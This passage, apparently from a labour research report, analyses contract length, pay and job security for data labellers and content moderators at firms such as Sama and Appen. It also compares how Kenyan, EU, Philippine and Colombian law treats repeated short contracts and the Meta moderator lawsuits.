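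The legal minimum isn't enough for a self-employed worker, who also pays for internet access, electricity and insurance. WageIndicator calculates a "Living Tariff" that includes these costs. Two in ten men reached it, some of them by working extremely long hours, and none of the women did.

Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. Women did an average of 20 unpaid hours, and 28% of men had spent time on unpaid training, administration or contact with possible clients. For a woman who earned the average amount in 160 paid hours, 20 unpaid hours would cut her pay per hour worked by 11%, from about 137 shillings to 121.

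People on several platforms worked considerably more than the average of 45 hours a week. Joan Kinyua, the association's president and a former labeller, said that a person could sit at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would come. Having several accounts makes it less likely that all the work stops at once, but workers have to spend more unpaid time watching for tasks.

Nine in ten respondents worried about their future, including everyone in their thirties or older. That figure may have been raised by the survey's timing, during Sama's layoffs, and by its reaching people through the association, which was helping workers who had lost their jobs. The timing is less likely to have affected the figures for pay and hours, although a sudden rise in the number of people looking for tasks could have lowered them.

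### How the cases compare

| Case | Hiring form | Length | Renewal | When work stops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen, Philippines | Employees | Length of project, no end date | New project if available | Unpaid time off | Fairwork: 129 survey responses, 14 interviews |
| Firms in four countries | Mainly outsourced workers | Short-term, by project or no contract | Unknown | Some abrupt dismissals | Equidem: 113 interviews |
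| CloudFactory, Kenya | Outsourced workers | 3 or 6 months on new projects | Unknown | Unknown | WageIndicator, with a workers' association |
| TikTok project, Lisbon | Outsourced employees | Open-ended | Not needed | Unknown | Two job adverts |
| TikTok, Berlin | In-house employees | Unknown | Unknown | Layoffs and a strike over severance | Press reports on about 150 jobs |
| Tinkogroup, mainly Ukraine | Contractors | Two-month verbal trial, then written agreement | No route to permanent job | Pay up to the last day | Fairwork: 23 survey responses, 8 interviews |
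| Chinese AI firms, Kenya | Informal | No contract | None | No promise of more work | Journalists' investigation |
| Mercor, Meta project | Contractors | Length of project | New project at lower pay | Project closed early | Business Insider: several contractors |

Kenya is the best place to test whether these differences come from the country, because several kinds of employer there hire from the same pool of workers. Sama matched contracts to projects, CloudFactory offers contracts of three or six months, and the recruiters on WhatsApp offer no written contract. National law can't explain these differences on its own, although weak enforcement may explain how hiring without a contract persists.

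Whether workers are hired as employees or contractors seems to matter more, judging by two projects that Meta cancelled. Sama's employees received redundancy notices when Meta left, while the contractors on Musen received an email and an offer of lower pay when that project ended. The notice period at Sama was very short, but the firm did have to follow a procedure.

Employee status alone doesn't guarantee continuous pay. Appen's staff are employees with written contracts, but they can still go home without pay when the client has no tasks. In this respect they are closer to Mercor's contractors than to employees whose wages continue until a set date. The difference between the two kinds of employee seems to come from the employer's choice of contract.

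The place of data work in the supply chain may also affect workers' job security. Rani and Williams surveyed data workers in Kenya and India for the International Labour Organization. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, they conclude that these workers lack the job security of the people who develop and test the algorithms.

The open-ended outsourced jobs in this evidence are in Europe, which could reflect stricter employment law or a shortage of applicants. Sama could have around 40,000 applicants at a time, while a firm in Lisbon that needs Danish speakers has far fewer to choose from and may have to offer better terms. Two adverts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but comparing contracts for common and rare languages at the same site could do so.

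Companies can also avoid a country's protections by moving the work. UNI Global Union found several cases in which moderators who complained or tried to organise faced threats to move the contract to another country.

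## Jobs that combine moderation and labelling

Workers who both moderate content and label data have the most precarious contracts, according to the first version of *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, which Pidoux and colleagues released in December 2025. The comparison includes only 17 such workers, and the version published in 2026 does not break down contract terms by role.

Other studies don't provide a second comparison. Equidem doesn't report separately on the moderators and labellers it interviewed, and Fairwork began studying Sama after the firm had stopped moderating content.

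### Three ways of doing both tasks

A worker can do moderation and labelling under one contract, do them in turn under successive contracts, or hold two separate jobs at once. If one contract covers both tasks, the worker's pay for both stops when it ends. If the worker changes task between contracts, the firm has to decide at that point whether to hire them again. Someone with two employers can lose one job and still have pay from the other.

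404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes how Michael Geoffrey Asia, who worked in Kenya, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data labelling company. While in that job, he took a second one writing sexual messages to strangers as the human behind a chatbot. After months of doing both, he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and he eventually stopped working for AI companies. He did not have a hybrid role, because the jobs were separate and neither involved moderating a platform. However, a survey in which people tick every kind of work they do could easily put someone with separate moderation and labelling jobs in the same category as someone who does both for one employer.

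It can also be hard to tell whether a single task is moderation or labelling. Sama workers read and classified text about violence, child abuse and self-harm to help train ChatGPT. They saw the kind of material that moderators see but had no posts to take down. Moderators often have to choose a label for the rule that a post breaks. Workers told Tighanimine and colleagues that they processed large numbers of "content labelling tickets" and that choosing the wrong label hurt their performance records. Moderators might disagree about whether this work counts as labelling.

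In the African questionnaire, 18 of the 78 moderators (23%) said they also labelled data. Three other respondents only labelled. The results don't show which of the 18 did both tasks under one contract, which did them in turn and which had two jobs. Union members told Pidoux and colleagues that outsourcing firms had separate departments for customer service, moderation and labelling. At a firm organised this way, a worker would probably have to change departments to do both.

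### Job titles and duties in the contracts

A contract may not show that a worker does more than one job. Teleperformance hired W1 and W3, two of the workers who later requested their files, as customer service representatives. W3 answered calls for companies such as the online retailer Zalando and also moderated content. W1 moderated content and trained new colleagues as a "feel-good manager". When it hired W1, the firm said the job would only involve translating text from a local language.

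Tighanimine and colleagues don't mention either of them labelling data for AI systems, so these aren't clear examples of the hybrid role. But they show how a firm could create one without writing a new contract. Teleperformance's terms referred to an attached job description, which was missing from the files it sent, and stated that "functions and duties may be altered at the discretion of management". Under that clause, a manager could presumably move a customer service representative to moderation and later to labelling.

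Sama's main employment contracts didn't describe the work. The title "Content Moderator" appeared only in the offer letter and the contract extension. W5 also received a document on the scope of the work, which didn't use the words "content moderation" or warn about disturbing material. It included "monitoring reports of abuse on the site", but mostly described the job in customer service terms. It was more precise about the skills Sama wanted, such as awareness of politics and society in the country whose posts the worker would review.

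A contract that lets managers change a worker's duties doesn't prove that the worker did both moderation and labelling, since the managers may never have used that right.

### Contract terms by role

The first version of the paper gives percentages for each role, from which it's possible to work out how many people answered each question. Some figures in this table also come from subtracting one role's answers from the total:

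| | Moderation only | Moderation and labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Contract under 3 months | 7 or 8 of 45 (16–18%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Contract of 6 months or more | 30 of 45 (67%) | 5 or 6 of 17 (29–35%) |
| Renewed at least once | 28 of 40 (70%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Renewed three or more times | 13 of 40 (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Contracted for over 8 hours a day | 17 of 44 (39%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
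| Paid $250 a month or less | 7 of 43 (16%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| In work when they replied | 9 of 60 (15%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Two rows contain a range because one person who only labelled seems to have answered the question about contract length, and the results don't show which answer that person gave.

Hybrid workers were more than twice as likely to have a contract of under three months. Seven of them (41%) had one, but if three of those seven had ticked a longer period, the share would have been 24%, the same as in the whole sample.

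Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the role made no difference. That probability is about 9% if eight of the people who only moderated had such short contracts, and about 4% if seven did. Researchers usually call a result below 5% statistically significant, so whether this gap is significant depends on one unidentified labeller's answer. The test also assumes random samples, which these weren't, and doesn't account for the many other measures on which Pidoux and colleagues could have compared the roles.

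The other rows give mixed results. Firms had renewed about the same share of workers in both roles. Very few people in either role were in work when they replied, and the difference between 11% and 15% amounts to less than one hybrid worker. If combining the tasks made people much more likely to lose their jobs, a larger gap might have appeared here, although so few people in either role were in work that there was little room for one.

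Some of the hybrid workers may have been freelance labellers who had once been moderators, in which case their short contracts would be weak evidence about jobs that combine the two tasks. Two of the 14 hybrid workers who gave their pay earned less than $100 a month, below the Kenyan minimum wage of about $118 that the paper cites. A full-time job at an outsourcing firm would normally pay more, so these two may have been working part-time or as freelancers. Two hybrid workers also worked entirely from home.

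Thirteen hybrid workers mentioned inconsistent hours, 13 mentioned unclear roles and 13 mentioned limited chances of advancement, whereas those who only moderated more often emphasised stress, low pay and fear of speaking out. One might expect unclear roles and irregular hours when a firm moves people between tasks, but neither measures how likely the job is to end.

### Why combining the tasks might reduce job security

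Suppose an outsourcing firm needs extra people for a moderation project this month and a labelling project next month. It hires someone to cover both. Because it expects each shortage to be temporary, it offers a short contract, and it keeps the duties vague so that the worker can change tasks. When the shortages end, the worker has no particular post they could ask to keep.

This argument can explain the figures only if hybrid workers do moderation to fill gaps between labelling projects. That is plausible because moderation and labelling work often arrive differently. According to GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), some data workers receive work as projects while others process queues of tasks. A labelling project may end once the client has enough labelled images, but a moderation queue refills as long as people keep posting, so a manager could put labellers on moderation while they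 wait for the next set of images.

But there is little direct evidence that firms hire hybrid workers for this purpose. The complaints about inconsistent hours fit the argument, but the long working days fit it less well. Ten of the 17 hybrid workers had contracts for more than eight hours a day, which seems a lot for people hired to cover occasional gaps. Sama could also meet a sudden need for staff by calling people back from the bench.

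The argument also holds only if contracts last as long as the project. Fairwork found that they did at Sama by 2025, but they did not always do so in 2023. Even when the firm matches contracts to projects, a worker who both moderates and labels gets a short contract only if their project is short. If the project lasts two years, the contract should too.

People who only moderated could also end up on short contracts when a project was closing. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo, two of the union members who worked on the study, moderated Facebook posts at Sama, Malgwi for about four years and Kgomo for about two. Their jobs ended just before their three-month contracts expired, when the work moved to Majorel.

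The two papers give different accounts of Sama's last renewals. Tighanimine and colleagues describe a one-week renewal, but the first version of the earlier paper describes a final renewal one week before the job ended. These could be two different renewals, or one of the papers could contain a mix-up between the length of a contract and the time left on the job. The one-week contract is therefore less certain than it looks from the later paper alone.

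Labelling contracts may also be shorter than moderation contracts, whether or not a job combines the two. In Cant and colleagues' study, many labellers at Sama had contracts of one or three months, so a worker there who did both jobs could have had a short contract simply because labellers did.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare hybrid workers with people who only labelled. If labellers had equally short contracts, combining the tasks would not be the cause. The questionnaire doesn't allow this comparison because only three respondents did labelling alone.

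Vague duties are the easiest part of the argument to confirm, but they aren't unique to hybrid workers. Contracts at Sama and Teleperformance were also vague for people who moderated content and answered customers. Clearer duties might not have helped them much at renewal, since workers usually have no right to another contract when a fixed-term one expires.

A broad description of duties could even help the worker while the contract is running. If a firm wants to make a moderator redundant, and the contract already allows managers to assign them labelling work, the moderator can ask why the firm doesn't do that instead. This argument would be harder to make if the contract covered only Facebook moderation.

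### Whether versatile workers are easier to redeploy

A worker who can do both tasks may be more secure, because the firm can move them to the other task when a project ends. The firm saves the cost of training a replacement, and the worker avoids redundancy or the bench. Sama did this on a small scale in 2022, when it moved most of the people on its OpenAI project to other work, though at lower pay.

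Sama's exit from moderation in January 2023 was a much bigger test. Meta was still paying for about 1,500 labelling jobs there. *Meta Is Being Sued in Kenya, Again* (Elliott, 2023) reported that 260 people had to look for another job, while the Financial Times had reported around 200 job cuts. On either figure, there were at least five labelling jobs for every moderator who lost a job.

Most of those jobs were already filled, but some would have opened up as labellers left. Vota cites an average tenure of 25 months at Sama's delivery centres in 2020. If that still held in 2023 and measured people's whole time at the firm, about 60 of the 1,500 labellers would have left each month (1,500 / 25). Sama could then have moved 200 to 260 moderators into labelling within about three to five months, if it hired nobody else for that work.

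Sama encouraged employees to apply for vacancies at its offices in Kenya and Uganda, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, which carries part of the Financial Times report. Sama did not promise to move them. It isn't clear how many applied or got a job. Some employees relied on work permits to stay in the region, so they may not have been able to wait several months for a vacancy.

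Sama had also closed the part of its labelling business closest to moderation. It told TIME that it would stop natural language processing, which involves teaching computers to handle human language, and concentrate on labelling images. A moderator's knowledge of a language and its slang would have been useful for labelling text, but it doesn't help much with drawing boxes around cars.

Experience also didn't guarantee a job at Majorel, the company that took over the moderation. A moderator whom Elliott calls David applied to continue the same work there and never heard back. Many of his colleagues had applied too, and a lawsuit accused Meta of telling Majorel not to hire former Sama moderators.

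By 2026 Sama no longer did any moderation, so when Meta cancelled its labelling work, Sama could not move the affected staff to moderation. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* reports that no other client was waiting to take on the staff. It also says Sama had no diversified source of revenue, which seems too strong, since Fairwork lists Microsoft, Sony and Walmart among its past clients. But Fairwork also put Sama's Kenyan workforce at over 3,000, so the 1,108 redundancies still affected roughly a third of it.

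In 2023, a moderator at Sama who could also label images might have kept a job there by switching to labelling. In 2026, having both skills would have been little help at the company.

### The two arguments in numbers

Both arguments can be correct, because being able to work on two projects is different from having a job that depends on both. Suppose a firm has one moderation project and one labelling project, each with an independent 20% chance of ending this month.

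A specialist works on only one of them and so has a 20% chance of losing their job. A worker who can move freely between the projects loses their job only if both end:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

Now take someone who moderates in the morning and labels in the afternoon. If neither project can pay for a full-time job alone, the firm may let this person go as soon as either one ends. The job survives only if both projects do:

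1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, or 36%

Both of these people would count as hybrid workers in a survey, but one has a risk nine times as high as the other.

The advantage of being able to move gets smaller with time, at least if the firm doesn't replace the projects that it loses. Someone who has already moved from one project to the other has nowhere else to go if that one ends. After three months, the chances of having lost the job are:

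| | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Works on one project only | 20% | 49% |
| Can move between the projects | 4% | 24% |
| Job depends on both projects | 36% | 74% |

The worker who can move starts with a fifth of the specialist's risk and ends with about half of it.

These figures also assume that the firm always has room on the other project. If it has room only some of the time, with probability *r*, the first month's risk becomes

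0.2 × (1 − 0.8*r*)

If a place is available half the time, the risk is 12%. If a place is never available, the risk is 20%, the same as for a specialist. For Sama's moderators in 2023, *r* depended on vacancies, work permits and whether managers thought a moderator could label images.

The assumption that the projects are independent doesn't suit Sama well either, because Meta bought both kinds of work. Suppose the same client pays for both projects and has a 10% chance of leaving altogether this month. To keep the total risk to each project at 20%, each must also have about an 11% chance of ending while the client stays. The worker who can move between them now has a risk of

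0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² ≈ 0.11, or 11%

For the worker whose job depends on both projects, the risk falls from 36% to 29%, because the projects are now more likely to end together than before. If the client always ended both together, all three workers would have the same 20% risk.

A second skill is most valuable when the two projects have different clients and the firm has vacancies. It may be a bad sign when neither project has enough work for a whole job. The questionnaire doesn't show which of these situations its 18 hybrid workers were in.

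### How differences between employers can mislead

Hybrid workers could have shorter contracts on average even if no firm treated them differently from anyone else. For example, firm A might put half of its staff on short contracts, whatever their role, while firm B never uses them. A survey reaches 18 hybrid workers, 16 of whom are at firm A, and 60 other workers, 24 of whom are at firm A:

| | Hybrid workers | Other workers |
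|---|---|---|
| Short contracts at firm A | 8 of 16 (50%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Short contracts at firm B | 0 of 2 | 0 of 36 |
| Short contracts overall | 8 of 18 (44%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Workers who both moderate and label appear more than twice as likely to have a short contract because most of them work at the firm that uses short contracts. Within each firm, combining the two roles has no effect on the chance of having one.

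These invented totals are close to the real ones, 41% and 16–18%, and the real respondents' employers did differ. Sama workers held 14 of the 15 contracts of under three months, so at least six of the seven hybrid workers with such contracts worked for Sama. But Pidoux and colleagues don't report how many of all the hybrid workers were at Sama.

Seven of the 17 hybrid workers had a short contract. If they had short contracts at the same rate as the whole sample, about four would have had one. If all 17 had worked at Sama, where at least 29% of people had a contract that short, the expected number would be at least five. The choice of employer could therefore account for at least one of the three extra short contracts.

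It could account for all three, because the 29% is a minimum. If Sama's true rate was about 41%, seven of the 17 would be likely to have short contracts even if it treated every role alike.

Researchers could check this by comparing hybrid workers with other moderators at the same firm. The questionnaire data probably already include the answers needed to do this for Sama, but the comparison would cover at most 48 people, some of whom worked for several firms, so the groups would be very small.

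A fair comparison of people within one firm would also have to match them by date and project. Sama closed its moderation business in 2023, and a moderator who left in 2021 could have had a very different last contract from one who stayed until the end. Someone who moved to labelling after the closure would have joined a department where one-month contracts were common.

### Whether short contracts create hybrid workers

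Cause and effect could also run the other way. Each time a firm renews someone's contract, it can give that person a different task, so people who have had many short contracts have had more chances to do both moderation and labelling.

Suppose a firm moves one worker in five to the other task at each renewal, and nobody changes task during a contract. Over a year, someone on three-month contracts goes through three renewals. The chance of having done both tasks by the end of the year is

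1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or 49%

Someone on a 12-month contract has had no renewals during the year, and so no chance to take on a second task. A survey at the end of the year would find that every hybrid worker had a three-month contract. But they had those contracts before they took on a second task, so combining the tasks can't have caused the short contracts.

The questionnaire gives some support to this explanation. Among hybrid workers, 47% had at least three renewals, compared with 33% of those who only moderated. But that could be because people on shorter contracts need more renewals to stay for the same length of time. The numbers are also small enough that two fewer hybrid workers with that many renewals would have removed the difference.

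If this explanation is right, doing both jobs could even be a sign that a firm wants to keep a worker. Someone who has moved from moderation to labelling and back has had their contract renewed several times, while a colleague the firm dropped after one contract never had the chance to do both. The first worker would look less secure in a survey of contract length but more secure in one that measured tenure.

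Knowing the order of events would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could ask each worker to list every contract, with its dates, employer, project and main task. If workers' contracts became shorter after they took on the second task, while those of colleagues on the same project did not, that would be much better evidence that combining moderation and labelling reduces job security. If the contracts were already short, the researcher would have to look for the cause in the firm or the project.

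## Legal limits on repeated short contracts

Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 sets no number of renewals after which a worker on short contracts gains a right to another contract, a permanent job, or severance pay if the renewals stop. The Philippines, Colombia and the countries of the European Union have firmer limits, but employers can lawfully avoid all of them.

### Expiry and dismissal in Kenya

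A Kenyan court that finds a dismissal unfair can award the worker up to 12 months' pay. Letting a fixed-term contract expire doesn't count as a dismissal, and the courts have generally held that such a contract doesn't entitle the worker to expect employment after it ends.

The act is stricter about casual work. If a firm hires someone by the day and the working days add up to a month of continuous work, that person moves by law onto a monthly contract with a notice period. No equivalent rule covers someone on a tenth three-month contract.

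A worker can still challenge a discriminatory non-renewal, such as one based on pregnancy, and under the act, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The women who said Sama had benched them shortly before their due dates might have had such a claim.

### When a worker can expect renewal

The main exception is what courts call a legitimate expectation of renewal. In *Transparency International Kenya v Omondi* (2023), Kenya's Court of Appeal said that this expectation becomes enforceable if the employer created it through regular practice or an express promise. The lower court in that case had mentioned repeated renewals and work past the end date as possible evidence. A worker's hope of staying isn't enough. A worker who wins is more likely to get money than another contract.

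It's unclear how this would apply to data workers. Four renewals in a row look like a regular practice, but a firm could reply that each one depended on the client's needs and the worker's scores. It could also point to wording like the statement in W1's letter from Teleperformance that the contract "may or may not be renewed". The worker's best answer might be the narrower claim that the firm always renewed people who met their targets while the project continued. To prove this, the worker would need the firm's records of who was renewed and why.

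Sama's 2023 promise to make one-year contracts the default might also have helped, but Sama made it to Fairwork and included exceptions for work that a client might cut.

### Redundancy under section 40

An employer who wants to end a contract early because there is no more work must follow section 40 of the act:

1. Write to the worker, or to the worker's union, and to the local labour officer at least a month ahead, with the reasons for the redundancies and their extent.
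2. Take account of length of service, skill, ability and reliability when choosing who leaves.
3. Give each person at least a month's notice or a month's wages instead.
4. Pay for unused leave, plus severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service.

Courts also generally expect the employer to consult workers before deciding. The press reported that Sama gave its staff short warning in April 2026, but not whether it paid them for the rest of the notice period.

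Recent rulings have made the employer's reasons easier to challenge. EY's *Kenya court emphasizes that employers must justify restructuring in terminating affected employees* (2026) describes a September 2025 decision in which the Employment and Labour Relations Court held that a redundancy notice must identify the departments or roles affected and that an employer can't rely on an undocumented claim of organisational change. The 2026 ruling that Techweez reported, which concerned layoffs at Nokia, requires proof that a job has become unnecessary. An outsourcing firm that has lost a client should find this easier to prove than a company that is reorganising. If a client cut an order from 100 workers to 60, however, the firm would still have to explain why it chose the particular people it laid off.

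None of this applies if the firm waits for the contract to expire, which is often cheaper. Making a worker with *y* completed years of service redundant costs about 1 + *y*/2 months' wages, counting one month's notice and half a month's severance per year. Waiting costs the wages left on the contract. After one year of service, waiting is cheaper if less than a month and a half remains. After four years, redundancy costs three months' wages, so on a three-month contract it never saves the firm money. Severance is meant to reward long service, but because it rises with service, a firm that looked only at cost would have the least reason to pay it to its longest-serving workers.

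This assumes that a court would add up the worker's service across all the contracts. If it counted each three-month contract separately, the worker would never complete a year and would get no severance.

### Brian's fifth contract

Brian, the invented worker from the first section, completed a year on four three-month contracts. Suppose he is in Nairobi, earns Sama's lowest salary of 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, and has now signed a fifth contract. When it ends, he will have worked for 15 months.

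| What happens | What Brian could claim in Kenya |
|---|---|
| The contract expires and nobody has promised another | Any wages and leave he is owed |
| It expires after a manager promised in writing to renew it | Compensation, probably at most 12 months' pay: 369,660 shillings ($2,856) |
| The firm makes him redundant after month 14 | A month's notice or pay (30,805 shillings), plus about 15,400 shillings in severance if his earlier contracts count |
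| The firm dismisses him for poor scores after month 14, without a hearing | Compensation of up to 12 months' pay, though a court might award much less because he had one month left |

Brian has almost no more protection at his fifth renewal date than he had at his first, unless the firm has led him to expect another contract. Keeping any message in which a manager discussed future work would help him.

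### The lawsuit over the 2023 dismissals

The Facebook moderators who sued in 2023 were challenging redundancies at Sama, so their case may not determine when a worker can expect a contract to be renewed. It could determine whether the client is responsible for how outsourced jobs end, which would matter to workers on contracts of any length.

Sama's moderators went to court in March 2023, after Meta arranged to move their work to Majorel. There were 43 petitioners at first and later about 185. They said they had lost their jobs for trying to organise a union and that Majorel was refusing to hire them. Foxglove, a British organisation that campaigns against abuses by technology companies, is supporting the moderators, so its accounts present their side. Its *Share your messages of support with the unfairly sacked content moderators* quotes a recruiter who called the ban on Sama candidates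 "a strict no".

A judge issued an emergency order that paused the layoffs and the move to Majorel until a hearing. On 11 May the court also ordered Sama to pay April salaries to moderators it had not paid, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Meta argued that it had no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. These are separate objections, because a court can have the power to hear a claim against a company that turns out not to be the employer. In April 2023, Justice Nduma of the Employment and Labour Relations Court let the claim against Meta go ahead in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*. The Court of Appeal upheld this decision in September 2024, MyJoyOnline reported.

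On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts on Facebook's own software, as Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. He also ordered Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Foxglove concludes in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the ruling made Facebook legally responsible for the workers.

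Ongaya was issuing interim orders, which apply until the court decides the whole case, and a judge who has heard all the evidence could disagree with him. His reasoning about software could be important if it is upheld, because many outsourced moderators and labellers work on a client's system. But many ordinary contractors also use their customers' software, so a court would probably also need to look at who set the targets and pay and who disciplined the workers.

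The parties tried mediation in August 2023 under Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, but it failed in October. DW reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In a statement to AFP that eNCA published, Sama said it had settled separately with about 60 moderators.

Sama also said that it had paid all moderators "with valid contracts" as the court had ordered. The phrase suggests a weakness in the interim protection for people on short contracts. If Sama treated a contract as invalid after its end date, an order against redundancies might not have protected someone whose contract ran out during the case. In the statement, Sama didn't say how many people went unpaid for this reason.

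In December 2023 the court found that Meta was not in deliberate contempt over the unpaid moderators. It gave their lawyer 45 days to amend the contempt application, according to Bizcommunity.

### Where the case stood in late 2026

The courts had settled that Meta could face trial but had not made a final ruling on whether the dismissals were lawful. Capital FM reported that the labour court had postponed a ruling due on 12 February 2026. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court refused Sama's request to throw out an amended petition and told both companies to respond. But that decision was procedural, and the petition belongs to Daniel Motaung, who sued in 2022 over working conditions and his own dismissal.

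In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility because it had never formally hired the moderators. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, and said the present system left workers chasing a contractor.

Sama's liquidation, which Perrigo reported the same month, makes this complaint more pressing. If the moderators win against Sama alone, they may have to share what is left of the company with its other creditors. They may also need a court's permission to continue their claim against it, depending on which Sama company is in liquidation and where. The liquidation doesn't end their claims against Meta or Majorel, but whether they are paid anything could now depend on who employed them.

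The amount the 185 moderators are seeking is uncertain. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts it at $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each, but Nothias gives the same figure for a compensation fund in a different lawsuit, over hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war. One of the reports may have mixed up the two cases.

The hate-speech case is in the High Court rather than the labour court. Muthoni reported newer claims by 30 former moderators over trauma and exploitation. The moderators could win compensation for psychological harm without a court deciding whether the 2023 redundancies were lawful.

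### European Union

An EU directive from 1999 requires every member state to prevent employers from abusing successive fixed-term contracts. Each country must adopt at least one of three measures:

- a requirement for an objective reason for each renewal
- a maximum total length
- a maximum number of renewals

The directive doesn't limit the first contract, and it doesn't say that the worker must become permanent if the country has another effective penalty.

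The EU's Court of Justice has blocked some ways of avoiding these rules. Greece used to treat contracts as successive only if they were no more than 20 working days apart, so an employer could restart the count by leaving someone without work for about a month. The court rejected this in *Adeneler* (2006). It was more sympathetic to employers in *Kücük* (2012), where a German court clerk had covered for absent colleagues on 13 contracts over 11 years. The judges said that a permanent need for substitutes didn't in itself make this an abuse, but that national courts must consider the number and total length of the contracts.

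Germany lets an employer use fixed terms without giving a reason for up to two years, with at most three renewals. Brian's fifth contract would be his fourth renewal, so he could claim a permanent job unless the firm had an objective reason for the fixed term. He would have to sue within three weeks of the contract's end date. German courts don't normally accept uncertainty about future orders as a reason, because they regard it as part of the employer's business risk. An outsourcing firm would therefore find it difficult to justify short contracts just by saying that a client might leave. The firm could still stop after the third renewal and hire somebody else.

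Portugal also allows three renewals, but together they can't last longer than the original contract. Brian would reach the limit after six months. The limit may be one reason the moderation jobs advertised in Lisbon were open-ended, although an employer there can use a contract with an uncertain end date for some projects.

Spain's 2021 labour reform went further. An outsourcing firm whose normal business is serving clients can't justify a temporary contract merely by saying that the work is for a client. It can instead use a permanent contract for intermittent work, known as *fijo-discontinuo*, under which the worker remains an employee but is unpaid between client contracts. This wait can last up to three months, unless an industry-wide agreement sets a different limit. Once the limit is reached, the firm must offer work or use the ordinary procedures for suspending or ending the job. The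 arrangement resembles benching at Sama, but with a time limit and a continuing contract. The worker may qualify for unemployment benefit while waiting.

Rules on fixed-term contracts can't preserve jobs once a client leaves. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the outsourcing firm Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025, after its contract with Meta ended. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package. A smaller union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs as retaliation against the workers, more than half of whom had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. Spanish law gave the unions something to negotiate over, which Sama's workers would not have had if their contracts had expired.

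### The Philippines

Under the Philippine Labor Code, a worker whose tasks are usually necessary or desirable in the employer's business is normally a "regular" employee, and the firm can dismiss regular employees only for a lawful reason. Probation normally lasts at most six months. Anyone who keeps working after that becomes regular, so Brian would have become a regular employee in month seven unless the firm could show that he was a genuine project or fixed-term employee.

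Employers have often tried to avoid the rule by hiring people for five months at a time, which is known as "endo", from "end of contract". The Philippine Supreme Court allows fixed terms if the worker agreed to them freely and the employer didn't use them to avoid giving job security. The court ruled in *Price v. Innodata* (2008) that people who formatted data on one-year contracts were regular employees, because formatting was part of the company's ordinary business. Innodata now sells training data for AI. A Philippine labelling firm would find it hard to argue that labelling was not part of its ordinary business.

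Project employment is the main lawful alternative. When hiring, the employer must tell the worker which project the job covers and either how long it should last or what will end it. When the project finishes, the job can end without the separation pay that a redundancy would require. But if the employer keeps rehiring the worker for the same essential tasks, a court may decide that the worker has become a regular employee.

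Appen's contracts in Imus list the conditions that end a project, so they seem to follow this model. Nearly half of the workers in Fairwork's survey had worked there for at least three years. They could argue that they have become regular employees, particularly if they have done similar labelling on one project after another. Appen would presumably answer that each project was separate.

The code also lets an employer suspend work without pay for up to six months if it has a genuine business reason. Philippine lawyers call this "floating status". After six months the employer must bring the worker back or end the job lawfully. If it does neither, courts can treat the suspension as a dismissal. Appen's "Mandatory Time Off" could therefore be lawful even when it lasts for months, as it sometimes did for Marites.

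### Colombia

Colombia tightened its rules in June 2025 with Law 2466, which makes permanent employment the norm. A fixed-term contract must be in writing and can't exceed four years, including extensions. An employer and worker can agree to extend a contract of less than a year, but the fifth and any later extension must last at least a year.

Brian's fifth three-month contract would be his fourth extension, so it would be lawful. If the firm wanted him after month 15, it would have to keep him for another year. The rule could help him, but it also gives the firm a reason to drop him at that point and start again with someone new.

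In Colombia, a firm that wants to let a fixed-term contract lapse must give 30 days' notice, or the contract renews automatically. If the firm ends the contract early without just cause, it owes the worker's wages for the remaining time. Losing a client isn't a listed cause, so a labeller dismissed halfway through a one-year contract because the client left could claim six months' pay. A guarantee like this would have helped Sama's workers in 2026, but it also gives firms a reason to avoid long fixed terms.

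Firms can avoid some of the limits on repeated short contracts by using a contract for a specific piece of work, which lasts until the work is done. If the worker carries on afterwards, the contract becomes permanent. The two sides can agree in writing to add a new and different project.

### The same contract under different rules

| | What triggers protection | Brian's position on his fifth three-month contract | How a firm can lawfully avoid it |
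|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | A promise or regular practice of renewal | Probably no right to stay | Make no promises and apply stated conditions for renewal |
| Germany | Over two years or three renewals without an objective reason | Permanent job if he sues in time | Stop at the limit, or show a genuine temporary need |
| Spain | No genuine temporary reason for the contract | Probably permanent | Use a permanent contract with unpaid gaps |
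| Philippines | Necessary work beyond probation, or repeated rehiring for the same tasks | Probably a regular employee | Hire for a genuine, clearly defined project |
| Colombia | Four short extensions, or four years in total | Next extension must last at least a year | Stop renewing, or hire for a specific piece of work |

All of these rules apply only to employees, so they don't cover real freelancers. A firm that calls its employees freelancers risks a lawsuit over their status.

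### Proposed rules for data workers

In June 2023, Kenya's labour court ordered several ministries and other bodies to review employment law on digital work, even though the ministries had not taken part in the case, according to McLaughlin's *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (2023).

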